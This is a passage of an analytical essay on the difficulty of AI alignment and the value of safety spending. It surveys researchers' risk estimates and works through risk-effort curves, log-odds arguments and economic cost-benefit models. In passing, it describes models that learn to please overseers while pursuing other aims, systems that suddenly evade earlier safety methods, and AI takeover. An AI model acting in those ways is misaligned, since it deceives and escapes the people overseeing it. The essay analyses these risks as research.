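Above level 3, good behavior in tests is no longer enough, because a model that understands its situation may have learned to please its overseers instead of doing what they want. Above level 7, Martin assumes that a system suddenly becomes so much more capable that it can evade every earlier method, which the researcher Nate Soares calls a *sharp left turn*. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), a follow-up, adds that progress at these levels can be illusory because methods that work on weaker systems fail on stronger ones.

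The scale ranks levels by difficulty but doesn't measure how much harder each one is than the last. Martin suspects a big jump in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and another between 7 and 8. So even if someone is 30% confident in each of levels 4, 5 and 6, we can't tell how much an extra year of research would help unless we also know how much work each level takes.

Martin also raises the possibility that a technique that falls short of the required level can make an AI system look safe and sell better without making it safe, which may speed up its use. The difficulty distribution leaves this out. In the simple model, insufficient work has no effect, but if Martin is right, it could raise the risk of catastrophe, and the risk curve would rise before it falls.

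The difficulty also depends on what counts as solving alignment. Some researchers want a method that works however intelligent the AI becomes. Martin considers it enough to align a system that can then reduce the danger from other AI, for example by doing safety research. The same person could reasonably rate the first goal at level 9 and the second at level 5.

### Where researchers stand now

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that he has never been more optimistic. Anthropic's models became better aligned over six months of 2025, according to automated audits, and simple changes to the training data were surprisingly effective. He argues that researchers don't have to align superintelligence directly. They have the easier goal of building a model they can trust that is as good as they are at alignment research, and they can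 read and check its work because it is in their own field. If people can solve the rest of the problem, such a model should be able to as well.

Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger also thinks well of current models but is more worried than Leike about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he accepts that alignment would be trivial, or about as hard as building the steam engine, if the only faults were ones people could easily detect. He thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo program, but doubts that it is as hard as P versus NP. His main reason for worry is that researchers can now check a model's behavior directly, but won't be able to once its actions become too complex for them to understand.

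Hubinger is unusual in giving probabilities for separate causes of failure. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem at 5–10% from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and at 10–15% from later training that accidentally selects a misaligned character. His highest estimate, 20–25%, was for training AI to pursue long-term goals in the real world. By late 2025 he had lowered the pretraining estimate to 1–5% but gave no new numbers for the other two. If those two were unchanged and the three causes were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic problem would have fallen only from 32–43% to 29–39%.

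He also supports using AI to do alignment research, but expects that people will still have to work on the hard parts. The AI doing the research must be aligned first, and a race between companies might leave too little time for it to finish.

Other researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment, so in his view future alignment research can reduce the risk by at most 5–8 percentage points. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that models learn human values from their training text, and that developers can recover from many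 failures because no single new model will be far enough ahead to take over.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are at the other end. Yudkowsky still fears that there will be too little time to learn from mistakes before AI reaches human level, and the sharp left turn implies that lessons from weaker systems might not help. Both want an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They don't think the problem is impossible in principle, but they expect it to need far more time than the present race allows, and perhaps different ideas. In their view, this makes a year of delay much more valuable than a year of today's research.

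*Alignment is infinite* argues that alignment is an infinitely rich subject, so no finite method could deal with it once and for all, and people would have to keep thinking about it for as long as minds keep developing. If so, the difficulty D has no finite value, and the danger is better described by a hazard rate that continuing work keeps low.

### Which beliefs make extra work valuable

The value of extra work depends, as before, on how likely D is to be close to the total effort people will have made when dangerous AI arrives. Probability placed on "trivial" or "impossible" therefore adds nothing to that value.

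Suppose that total will be somewhat above the 10,000 person-years spent so far. The table gives three invented sets of beliefs, using ranges of effort divided at 30,000 person-years (steam engine safety) and 3.5 million (Apollo). Each set spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of effort within each range.

| | Optimist | Undecided | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already solved, below 10,000 | 70% | 15% | 1% |
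| 10,000 to 30,000 | 20% | 25% | 4% |
| 30,000 to 3.5 million | 5% | 40% | 15% |
| Out of reach | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Gain from doubling 10,000 to 20,000 | 12.6 points | 15.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Gain from doubling 100,000 to 200,000 | 0.7 points | 5.8 points | 2.2 points |

The gains are increases in the chance of solving the problem, before multiplying by q − r. The undecided person values both doublings most. The optimist values the early doubling five times as much as the pessimist does, but by 100,000 person-years the pessimist values another doubling three times as much as the optimist does. An optimist who thinks safety work is nearly finished and a pessimist who thinks it is nearly hopeless can therefore agree that extra work is worth little, even though they disagree almost completely about the risk.

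Hubinger thinks there is a serious possibility that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program. If he is right, returns to safety work continue through many more doublings of cumulative effort. Leike thinks the remaining human task is to build one trustworthy AI researcher, which would mean that most of the value of human work comes before that AI is built.

### Reading a slope from two estimates

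One person's estimates at two levels of safety effort are more informative than estimates from two people, because the person's other beliefs stay roughly the same. Few people have published both estimates.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated the risk of catastrophe in July 2026. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says he thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the current race continues. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% under his group's "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to slow down. His colleague Larsen described the plan as spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

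If "more likely than not" means 50%, and effort is one year of safety work in the race and ten under the plan, then risk falls 35 points, from 50% to 15%, as effort grows tenfold. The elasticity is ln(50/15)/ln(10), or about 0.52. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of effort removes 35/log₂(10), or about 10.5 points.

Two points don't determine the shape of the curve between them. The table shows what four curves through both points imply about individual years.

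| Curve | Fall in risk from the second year | Fall in risk from the tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity | 15.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Logarithmic | 10.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Exponential decay to zero | 6.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Straight line | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |

A one-year delay would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4 to 15 percentage points. With a sharp threshold, it could lower it by all 35 points or not at all.

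Greenblatt's estimates, described earlier, span a wider range: a 75% risk of AI takeover with almost no dedicated effort and 7% with strong international cooperation and a decade of work. Transformer quotes him as writing that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". Technically, the elasticity exceeds one only if risk falls by a larger factor than effort rises. Between his two scenarios, risk falls by a factor of about 11. If the second involves 100 times as much effort as the first, the average elasticity is about 0.5, much like Kokotajlo's, and each doubling of effort removes about ten percentage points of risk on a logarithmic curve. If it involves 1,000 times as much, the elasticity is about 0.34 and each doubling removes about seven points. The larger multiple is plausible because the first scenario involves almost no dedicated effort.

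As with Greenblatt's scenarios, some of Kokotajlo's 35 points would come from political changes rather than research. Plan A also requires companies to publish their research methods and lets rivals catch up. Its designers give it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

### What the opinions rest on

Nobody has yet tried to align a system far more intelligent than its overseers, so every estimate here extrapolates from weaker models, theory or other technologies. The optimists acknowledge this. Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" and calls the problem of overseeing superhuman systems unsolved. The same audits can therefore support both Garriga-Alonso's view that the work is mostly done and Hubinger's view that the hard part hasn't begun.

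With so little direct evidence, opinions range widely. One commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* cites a forecasting tournament among subject experts and forecasters with strong records. Their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Another commenter, titotal, warns of selection effects in such surveys, since "AI ethicists" are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Olah, Hubinger and Leike, whose views appear in much of this debate, all work for the same company.

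Measuring work in units of human effort adds another source of error. One reader of *How hard a problem is alignment* objected that a person-year in the 2020s achieves more than one in the 1800s because of better tools and faster communication. The writer replied that the estimate that 10–20% of the work is done already reflects recent productivity. This answers the objection for the forecast of remaining work, but not for the comparison with steam engines.

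AI makes the problem much larger. If the kind of AI that proved famous conjectures in 2026 settled P versus NP next year, the second-hardest label on Olah's chart would stand for a modest amount of human work, though alignment might be no easier than before. A researcher who chose that label in 2023 meant that alignment was almost beyond human ability, and the label no longer reliably conveys this.

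AI may not speed up alignment as much as it has sped up mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but Hubinger thinks the hard part of alignment is that people can't verify what a smarter system is doing. Leike reports little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, even though his team spent much of 2025 on ways to oversee them. He expects to get around this partly by automating the areas of alignment research where progress is measurable.

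In Kokotajlo's forecast, the fall in risk per doubling of safety effort depends heavily on whether we measure effort in calendar years or person-years. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. Counted naively, they would contribute 100 billion person-years every year, ten million times the roughly 10,000 that people have spent so far. That is about 23 doublings, so his 35-point fall in risk comes to only 1.5 points per doubling, compared with 10.5 when we count calendar years. The true multiple is smaller than ten million, since AI would also do safety research during a race.

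The naive count also treats every copy as an independent researcher. A commenter on Leike's post points out that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model tend to make the same ones. A billion copies with the same blind spot could do an enormous amount of work without getting any closer to a solution.

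## What if safety work achieves little until there is enough of it?

With logarithmic returns, the first researchers in a field achieve the most per person. Some people who expect alignment to be very hard believe instead that small efforts achieve almost nothing and only a large one has a real chance of success. Their models have *increasing returns* over part of the range, meaning that each unit of effort there is worth more than the one before.

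### From a step to an S-curve

Suppose everyone knows that a solution takes exactly 10,000 researcher-years. As before, the risk is 50% if the problem is unsolved and 2% if it is solved. The first 9,999 researcher-years do not change the risk. The 10,000th lowers it by 48 percentage points, and later years have no further effect.

A donor who can pay for one year therefore needs to know how much everyone else will fund. The donation is worth 48 points if the total would otherwise stop at 9,999, and nothing if it would stop at 5,000 or 12,000. Donors can avoid this problem by pledging money on condition that others pledge enough to reach the threshold.

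In practice nobody knows where the threshold is. If belief about D forms a hump, the chance that effort has passed D follows an S-curve. A convenient hump is the logistic distribution with center m and spread s:

p = Pr(D ≤ E) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E − m)/s)).

One more unit of effort then adds p(1 − p)/s to the chance of a solution. This gain is greatest at E = m. The table uses a center, m, of 10,000 researcher-years and two invented values for the spread, s.

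| Researcher-years, E | Chance of a solution, s = 1,000 | Value of the next year | Chance of a solution, s = 3,000 | Value of the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.0007 points | 16% | 0.0045 points |
| 8,000 | 12% | 0.0105 points | 34% | 0.0075 points |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.0250 points | 50% | 0.0083 points |
| 15,000 | 99.3% | 0.0007 points | 84% | 0.0045 points |

At 5,000 researcher-years, the less certain person values another year almost seven times as much as the more certain person does, although both expect the threshold in the same place. Returns therefore increase steeply only for someone who is fairly confident about how much work the problem needs. For someone unsure even of the order of magnitude, the log-uniform distribution applies again, and returns diminish from the start.

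### The logistic success curve

Eliezer Yudkowsky puts odds instead of effort on the horizontal axis. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional investor asks a security expert to advise the careless head of a company that builds trading drones, arguing that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. The expert replies that work on such a project multiplies its odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds are a million to one against, good advice might improve them to 200,000 to one, and the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%. For a project that starts at 15%, it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

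The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance to 47%. That gain of 32 points is about 80,000 times the gain for the hopeless project.

If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the *log-odds* are L = ln(p/(1 − p)). Solving for p gives the logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + exp(−L)), whose slope is p(1 − p). As *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains, the log-odds scale stretches out probabilities near zero and one. Going from 99% to 99.9% is as far on this scale as going from 50% to 91%.

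Doubling the odds always adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log-odds, but the gain in probability depends on the starting point.

| Survival before | Odds before | Odds after doubling | Survival after | Slope, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1:99 | 2:99 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 2:1 | 67% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 9:1 | 18:1 | 95% | 0.09 |

If doubling the odds of survival takes the same effort in every case, people should work on the cases where the odds are closest to even. This also holds for someone who doesn't know which case is real. Suppose the three rows are equally likely scenarios and a research project can help in only one of them. Doubling the odds in the middle scenario raises the overall chance of survival by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 in the easy scenario and 0.3 in the hard one. Greenblatt considers both the likelihood and the risk of his five scenarios and concludes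 that most effort should go to Plans C and D, which lie between strong international cooperation and almost no effort.

The rule has limits. A person who gives the hard scenario a 90% chance and the other two 5% each should be nearly indifferent between the hard scenario and the middle one, because 90% of a one-point gain is about as much as 5% of a 17-point gain. Yudkowsky's expert also objects to habitually assuming away every fact that would make success impossible. He could just about accept one such assumption in a lifetime. After five such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the plan would fit a world with a 0.03% chance of existing.

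The more serious gap is that the logistic curve doesn't show how much effort it takes to double the odds. Suppose 100 researcher-years give a 1% chance of survival, and each doubling of effort doubles the odds. One more researcher-year then adds 0.01 percentage points. By 9,900 researcher-years the chance is 50%, but another researcher-year adds only 0.0025 points. Returns diminish throughout, even though the chance of success follows a logistic curve in log-odds. Yudkowsky's argument implies increasing returns only if each additional unit of effort, rather than each doubling, multiplies the odds by about the same factor.

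### Death with dignity

By 2022, Yudkowsky thought survival was so unlikely that even doubling the chance would leave it near zero. Under the slogan "death with dignity", he proposed that people measure their contributions by how much they raise humanity's log-odds of survival. A project that doubles a tiny chance adds one bit. Going from a one-in-a-million chance to even odds takes about 20 bits, so early contributions count on this scale long before they noticeably change the probability. He also wanted to discourage people from escaping into schemes that could work only if the problem were much easier than they believed.

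*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts, for the sake of argument, that people should maximize the log-odds of survival. It objects that "die with dignity" is a depressing slogan and that demoralized people may achieve less.

Average log-odds are also a poor basis for choosing between options. Suppose one option gives a 10% chance of survival, and the other gives either 1% or 40%, depending on a coin flip. The second option gives a 20.5% chance overall. But its average log-odds are −2.5, compared with −2.2 for the first, so anyone who maximizes average log-odds would choose the first and give up about half the chance of survival.

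The preference for even odds also assumes that the danger occurs only once. If it recurs, halving a risk of 50% per century raises humanity's expected lifetime from two centuries to four, and halving it again adds another four. Low risks are then the most valuable to reduce, unless the effort needed for each halving rises as fast as the benefit.

### When several developers share the work

A single total for safety effort doesn't show how the work of different companies combines. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules for combining separate contributions into a shared benefit, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI example of each. The table applies the rules to five developers who contribute 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 units.

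| Rule | Example in AI safety | Effective effort | Where ten more units help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | Shared standards for assessing safety | 200 | Anywhere |
| Weakest link | Basic safeguards wherever anyone develops AI | 10 | Only at the developer with 10 |
| Best shot | A breakthrough in formal verification that everyone can use | 100 | Only at the developer with 100 |

The weakest-link rule is an extreme case, because every developer may add some risk. Suppose five developers each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.95⁵, or 77%, and with ten developers it would be 60%. For the overall chance to reach 95%, each of the five would need a 99% chance. If one developer has only a 50% chance and the other four stay at 95%, the overall chance drops to 41%, and a one-point improvement at that developer helps about twice as much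 as the same improvement at any other.

These figures assume that failures are independent. If all five use the same methods and would fail together, the overall chance of safety is 95%. Under the best-shot rule, where one safe system could protect everyone, shared flaws lower the chance of safety instead. Five independent attempts would all fail about once in three million times, while five copies of the same attempt would all fail 5% of the time.

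The rule for combining efforts also affects how much developers choose to do. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down for safety bears the cost while society gets the benefit. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models participants who each add effort until another unit would cost them more than they gain from it. As an illustration, suppose x units of effective effort succeed with probability 1 − exp(−x), and one developer values success at ten times the cost of a unit and another at twice that cost. Under summation, the first developer does all the work and success has a 90% chance, close to the 92% that would be best for the two together. Under the weakest-link rule, the first has no reason to do more than the second, so the chance is at most 50%, although 83% would be best for the two together.

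Hirshleifer nevertheless found that underinvestment is less severe under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and more severe under best shot. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can rely on others to make up for their own lack of effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction on people in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed it.

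Differences between participants explain why the numerical example has such a bad outcome. Varian shows that identical participants reach the best possible outcome under the weakest-link rule, but that reliability falls as more participants with different costs join, because the one with the highest costs sets the level. AI companies differ in how much they care about safety and what they can afford, so the experiments are less reassuring for them. *On the voluntary provision of "weakest‐link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) finds that lower costs for even one participant benefit all of them. A small donor could therefore do more good by funding free safety tools for a developer that lags behind than by funding another researcher at the most careful company.

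### Is AI safety all or nothing?

Safety work might have a threshold partly because a single missing component can ruin the whole system. Yudkowsky's expert argues that nobody can add security to a finished system, because every part an attacker can reach must be secure. Closing 19 of 20 holes may achieve little against an attacker who will find the last one, and a capable misaligned AI could search for holes too.

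A project may also need a minimum team. For a secure operating system, the fictional expert wants three experienced professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder, and considers a lone adviser useless. He expects the work to add at least two years or 50% to the development time, whichever is less. These judgments are about computer security, and nobody has measured a comparable minimum for AI.

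Politics also has thresholds. A bill that gets 45 votes out of 100 fails, just like one that gets 20. But supporters can carry over to the next attempt, so work on a failed bill may still bring a later one closer to passing.

Partial progress is more useful when several defenses stand between a danger and its worst outcome. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving a global catastrophe. If a danger has a 20% chance of getting past the first defense, 50% past the second and 40% past the third, the risk of extinction is 4%. Halving any of the three figures halves the total, as *Defense in depth* notes. Progress therefore doesn't have to reach a threshold before it reduces the risk, though an AI that can defeat one defense may be good at defeating the others.

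Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* applies a similar idea to early artificial general intelligence. Developers who can't solve alignment might still catch a misaligned model and correct it, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Such safeguards lower q, the risk if the problem remains unsolved, and even imperfect ones can lower it somewhat.

*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* argues that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grows, and that alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects and information security can each improve the odds. Its disagreement with Yudkowsky over whether failure is the default greatly affects how much progress in a single area is worth. If survival required success in all four areas and each had an independent 30% chance, the chance of survival would be 0.8%,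 and doubling the chance in one area would add only 0.8 percentage points. If instead the risk starts at 50% and progress in any area removes a fifth of it, the first success lowers the risk by ten percentage points.

### What a small contributor should do

Increasing returns matter more to large funders than to small ones. In the first table, with a spread of 1,000, a funder who moves the field from 8,000 to 12,000 researcher-years raises the chance of a solution by 76 percentage points. Multiplying the gain from the next researcher-year by 4,000 would predict a rise of only 42 points. A donor who pays for one researcher-year can rely on the slope alone, because the curve is practically straight over so short a distance.

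As before, a researcher's effect depends on the slope at the field's eventual total, but on an S-curve that slope can be steeper than today's. With a spread of 3,000, a researcher who joins when the total is 5,000 adds 0.0045 points if the field stops there, and 0.0083 points if it will reach 10,000 in time anyway.

Small thresholds along the way need not discourage donors either. Suppose every 50 donations pay for one new research team, and a donor has no idea how many people have already given. The donation has a one-in-50 chance of completing a team, so on average it adds a fiftieth of a team, the same as if returns were smooth. A donor who can see the count can use it to give where the next donation completes a team. Similarly, a researcher can join a group that lacks one essential skill they have, instead of starting alone on a problem that needs ten people.

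## How much spending does a standard cost-benefit model justify?

The slope of the risk curve measures how much another unit of effort lowers the risk. To decide whether that reduction is worth the money, a funder also has to put a dollar value on avoiding catastrophe. Governments already do this for smaller dangers. US agencies value a policy expected to save one life at about $10 million, a figure economists call the *value of a statistical life*.

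Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies this price to AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones also points to COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Both comparisons concern the value of removing a risk. A budget also depends on how much risk the money removes, so Jones needs a curve relating risk to spending.

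### Deriving the spending rule

Jones considers a typical person who divides income y between consumption c and safety spending E. A catastrophe can happen only once, at the end of a period of about ten years, with probability P(E). (Jones writes this as δ(x), but it is a one-time probability and not a hazard rate of the kind used in models of growing economies.) If the person survives, the rest of their life has value V, which a discount factor β reduces because it comes later. The person chooses E to maximize

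u(c) + (1 − P(E))·βV,

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption. One more dollar of safety spending costs u′(c), the satisfaction that the last dollar of consumption would have brought. It gains −P′(E)·βV, the fall in risk times the value of what is at stake. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

u′(c) = −P′(E)·βV.

Now multiply both sides by E and divide by u′(c)·c. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, then E/c equals s/(1 − s), and the condition becomes

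s/(1 − s) = [−E·P′(E)/P(E)] × P(E) × [βV/(u′(c)·c)].

The three factors are the elasticity of risk with respect to safety spending, the risk itself, and the value of remaining life as a multiple of annual consumption. Average US consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a remaining life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones assumes a 1% risk and guesses that the elasticity is at least 0.01. At 0.01, doubling safety spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.993%. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, and Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be optimal.

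### An exponential fall to a floor

For a fuller answer, Jones replaces the guessed elasticity with a curve:

P(E) = (1 − φ)P₀ + φP₀·exp(−kE).

P₀ is the risk with no safety spending and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. The rest, (1 − φ)P₀, is irreducible. If we measure E in years of GDP, k determines how much of the removable risk each year's worth of GDP eliminates. (Jones writes the exponent as −αNx, where N people each spend x and α is the effectiveness of their spending.)

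In the baseline, P₀ is 1% and φ is one half, so no budget can bring the risk below 0.5%. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, which lowers the total from 1% to 0.75% and makes k equal to ln 2, or 0.69. The danger arrives after ten years, when someone who is now 40 with 40 years left will have only 30. Jones therefore reduces the value of life to $7.5 million, which comes to about 120 years of consumption after discounting at 1% a year. He gives no weight to future generations in the baseline, and he assumes that if consumption halves, the last dollar is worth four times as much.

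With these values, Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That removes two thirds of the removable risk and leaves 0.67%. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Optimal spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
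| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Spending can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
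| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The optimal budget is largest when safety work is moderately effective. Less effective work reduces risk too little to justify as much spending, while more effective work removes most of the risk for a smaller sum.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The initial risk, for example, ranged from 0% to 2%, and the removable share from 0% to 100%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When Jones raised the maximum initial risk to 10%, average optimal spending rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of simulations with zero spending fell to 12.8%.

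Each simulation finds the best budget for someone who knows the true parameter values. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing them, and the average of the 10 million simulated budgets is generally not the best choice.

### A mismatch between years and decades

Simple arithmetic on Jones's own figures contradicts the baseline result, though this is not a published criticism. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $86,000 per person. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, while Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at only 0.6 years of GDP.

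The discrepancy seems to come from the units. In the spending rule, E and c are both totals for the whole period, so the value of life should be a multiple of consumption over the same period. Ten million dollars is 180 times yearly consumption, or 18 times consumption over ten years. Jones uses 180 with a ten-year period, which makes safety spending look ten times as worthwhile as it is. The same correction reduces the first estimate from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18% a year for ten years. That is about $155 per person per year, or more than $50 billion a year for the United States.

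With consistent units, the first dollar of spending in the baseline buys 0.69 × 0.5% × 122, or about 42 cents' worth of safety. Later dollars buy less, so the best budget is zero. The best budget is also zero in every other row of the table except the last, where some weight on future generations justifies spending just under 5% of GDP a year. In the simulations, zero would be best in roughly 85% of the draws instead of a third.

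The corrected model can still justify very large budgets if the initial risk is higher. With a ten-year period, the mismatch has the same effect as multiplying the initial risk by ten, so 15.8% of GDP is the correct figure for an initial risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With the other parameters at their baseline values, some spending is worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%.

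Later versions keep the original result. In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least 1.8% of GDP "likely optimal", then softened this to "could be optimal" in the March version. Jones published the paper later that year as the final chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, with a nearly unchanged abstract. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by the book's editors Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, still gives a baseline of around 16%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the optimal amount at 1% of US GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year.

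In the talk slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also defends a lower figure, saying it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. If this means $100 billion a year for ten years, the $1 trillion total must lower the risk by about 0.04 percentage points to pay for itself. The baseline curve implies a reduction about a quarter as large.

### What the exponential form contributes

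An exponential curve is steepest at zero spending, but its slope there is finite, so the first dollar has a finite benefit. If that benefit is worth less than a dollar, the best budget is zero. This is why optimal spending is zero in some of the simulations. Jones notes that even in the original calculation, a fivefold drop in effectiveness or an initial risk of 0.1% would make zero spending optimal.

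Zero spending is never optimal on a curve with an infinite slope at zero, because the benefit of a small enough first contribution always exceeds its cost. Suppose we replace kE in the exponent with k√E. The new curve still starts at 1%, falls to 0.75% after spending equal to a year's GDP, and has the same floor. With consistent units and the other baseline values, the optimal budget is now about 0.34% of GDP a year, or roughly $105 billion for the United States, and its benefits are about twice its cost. The difference comes entirely from the start of the curve, where the first 3.4% of a year's GDP removes 12% of the removable risk, compared with 2.3% on the exponential curve.

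Jones sets the effectiveness of spending by asking what a full year's GDP would achieve. Nobody has experience with safety spending on that scale, and governments are choosing among budgets hundreds of times smaller. Even given an answer, the choice of function determines how much the first few billion dollars would do. In practice, the infinite slope at zero effort doesn't guarantee that more spending is worthwhile, because people have already done some safety work and the slope at today's total is finite.

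The exponential also produces an elasticity of 0.275 at the baseline optimum, 27 times the 0.01 Jones assumed in the simple estimate, though the elasticity is zero when spending is zero. This difference is the main reason the fuller model justifies spending 15.8% of GDP and the simple one 1.8%. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York converts the simple estimate to dollars (0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000 per person) and puts two question marks over the 0.01.

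### How much risk does a dollar remove?

Neither number is based on data. Jones picked 0.01 because it seemed plausible and let the effectiveness parameter range from almost no effect to almost complete success. Other cost-benefit studies make quite different assumptions.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and put the risk from these three sources at about 1.85% per decade. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the low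 end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the argument hardly depends on future generations.

On Jones's baseline curve, spending $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the 0.1 points that Shulman and Thornley assume. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate, which would make the gap five times as large. They argue that the reduction would be at least 0.1 points because, among 1,000 worlds that fit everything we know, the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one.

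We also can't infer much about AI from their total. About $300 billion of the itemized costs is for pandemic defenses, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. If the pandemic measures produce most of the reduction in risk, the package could pass the test even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) do not model how effective safety spending is. They compare a future with dangerous AI to one in which people pay a fixed share of consumption every year, forever, and are certain to be safe. Even with a risk of about 1%, the most that a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would pay is at least 10% of consumption. That payment is for complete safety, which is not available. An actual budget should be lower to the extent that the spending might fail to prevent a catastrophe.

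### What the money would buy

Jones treats safety spending as separate from AI development, but Lashkari doubts that the two can be separated, because most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. Total investment in AI was about 1% of US GDP when Lashkari wrote, so a safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would have been many times larger. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically. If so, most of the cost of reducing the risk is the benefits of AI that people give up, which Jones's model doesn't include.

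Lashkari also questions the comparison with COVID-19, which killed identifiable people and had fairly clear prevention costs. AI might instead cause a permanent concentration of power or deprive people of meaningful work, and the value of a statistical life doesn't put a price on either. Surveys of AI researchers are also a weak basis for estimating the risk, since question wording can influence the answers and people are often overconfident.

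Lashkari also suggests that a planner who distrusts every estimate might prepare for the worst plausible case. This wouldn't necessarily increase the budget. Heavy spending makes sense if the worst case is a 10% risk that money can reduce, but it is a waste if the worst case is a danger that no research can affect. The model also fixes the budget for the whole period, although people could adjust it as they learned more about the danger.

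In *Existential AI risk* (2025), Judith Chevalier, another economist who discussed the paper, uses US asteroid defense to estimate how much governments actually pay to prevent extinction. By her figures, the defense cost about $3 billion and lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. That saves roughly 4,000 lives in expectation, at about $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses. At Chevalier's value, the best budget in Jones's baseline is zero even without the correction to the units.

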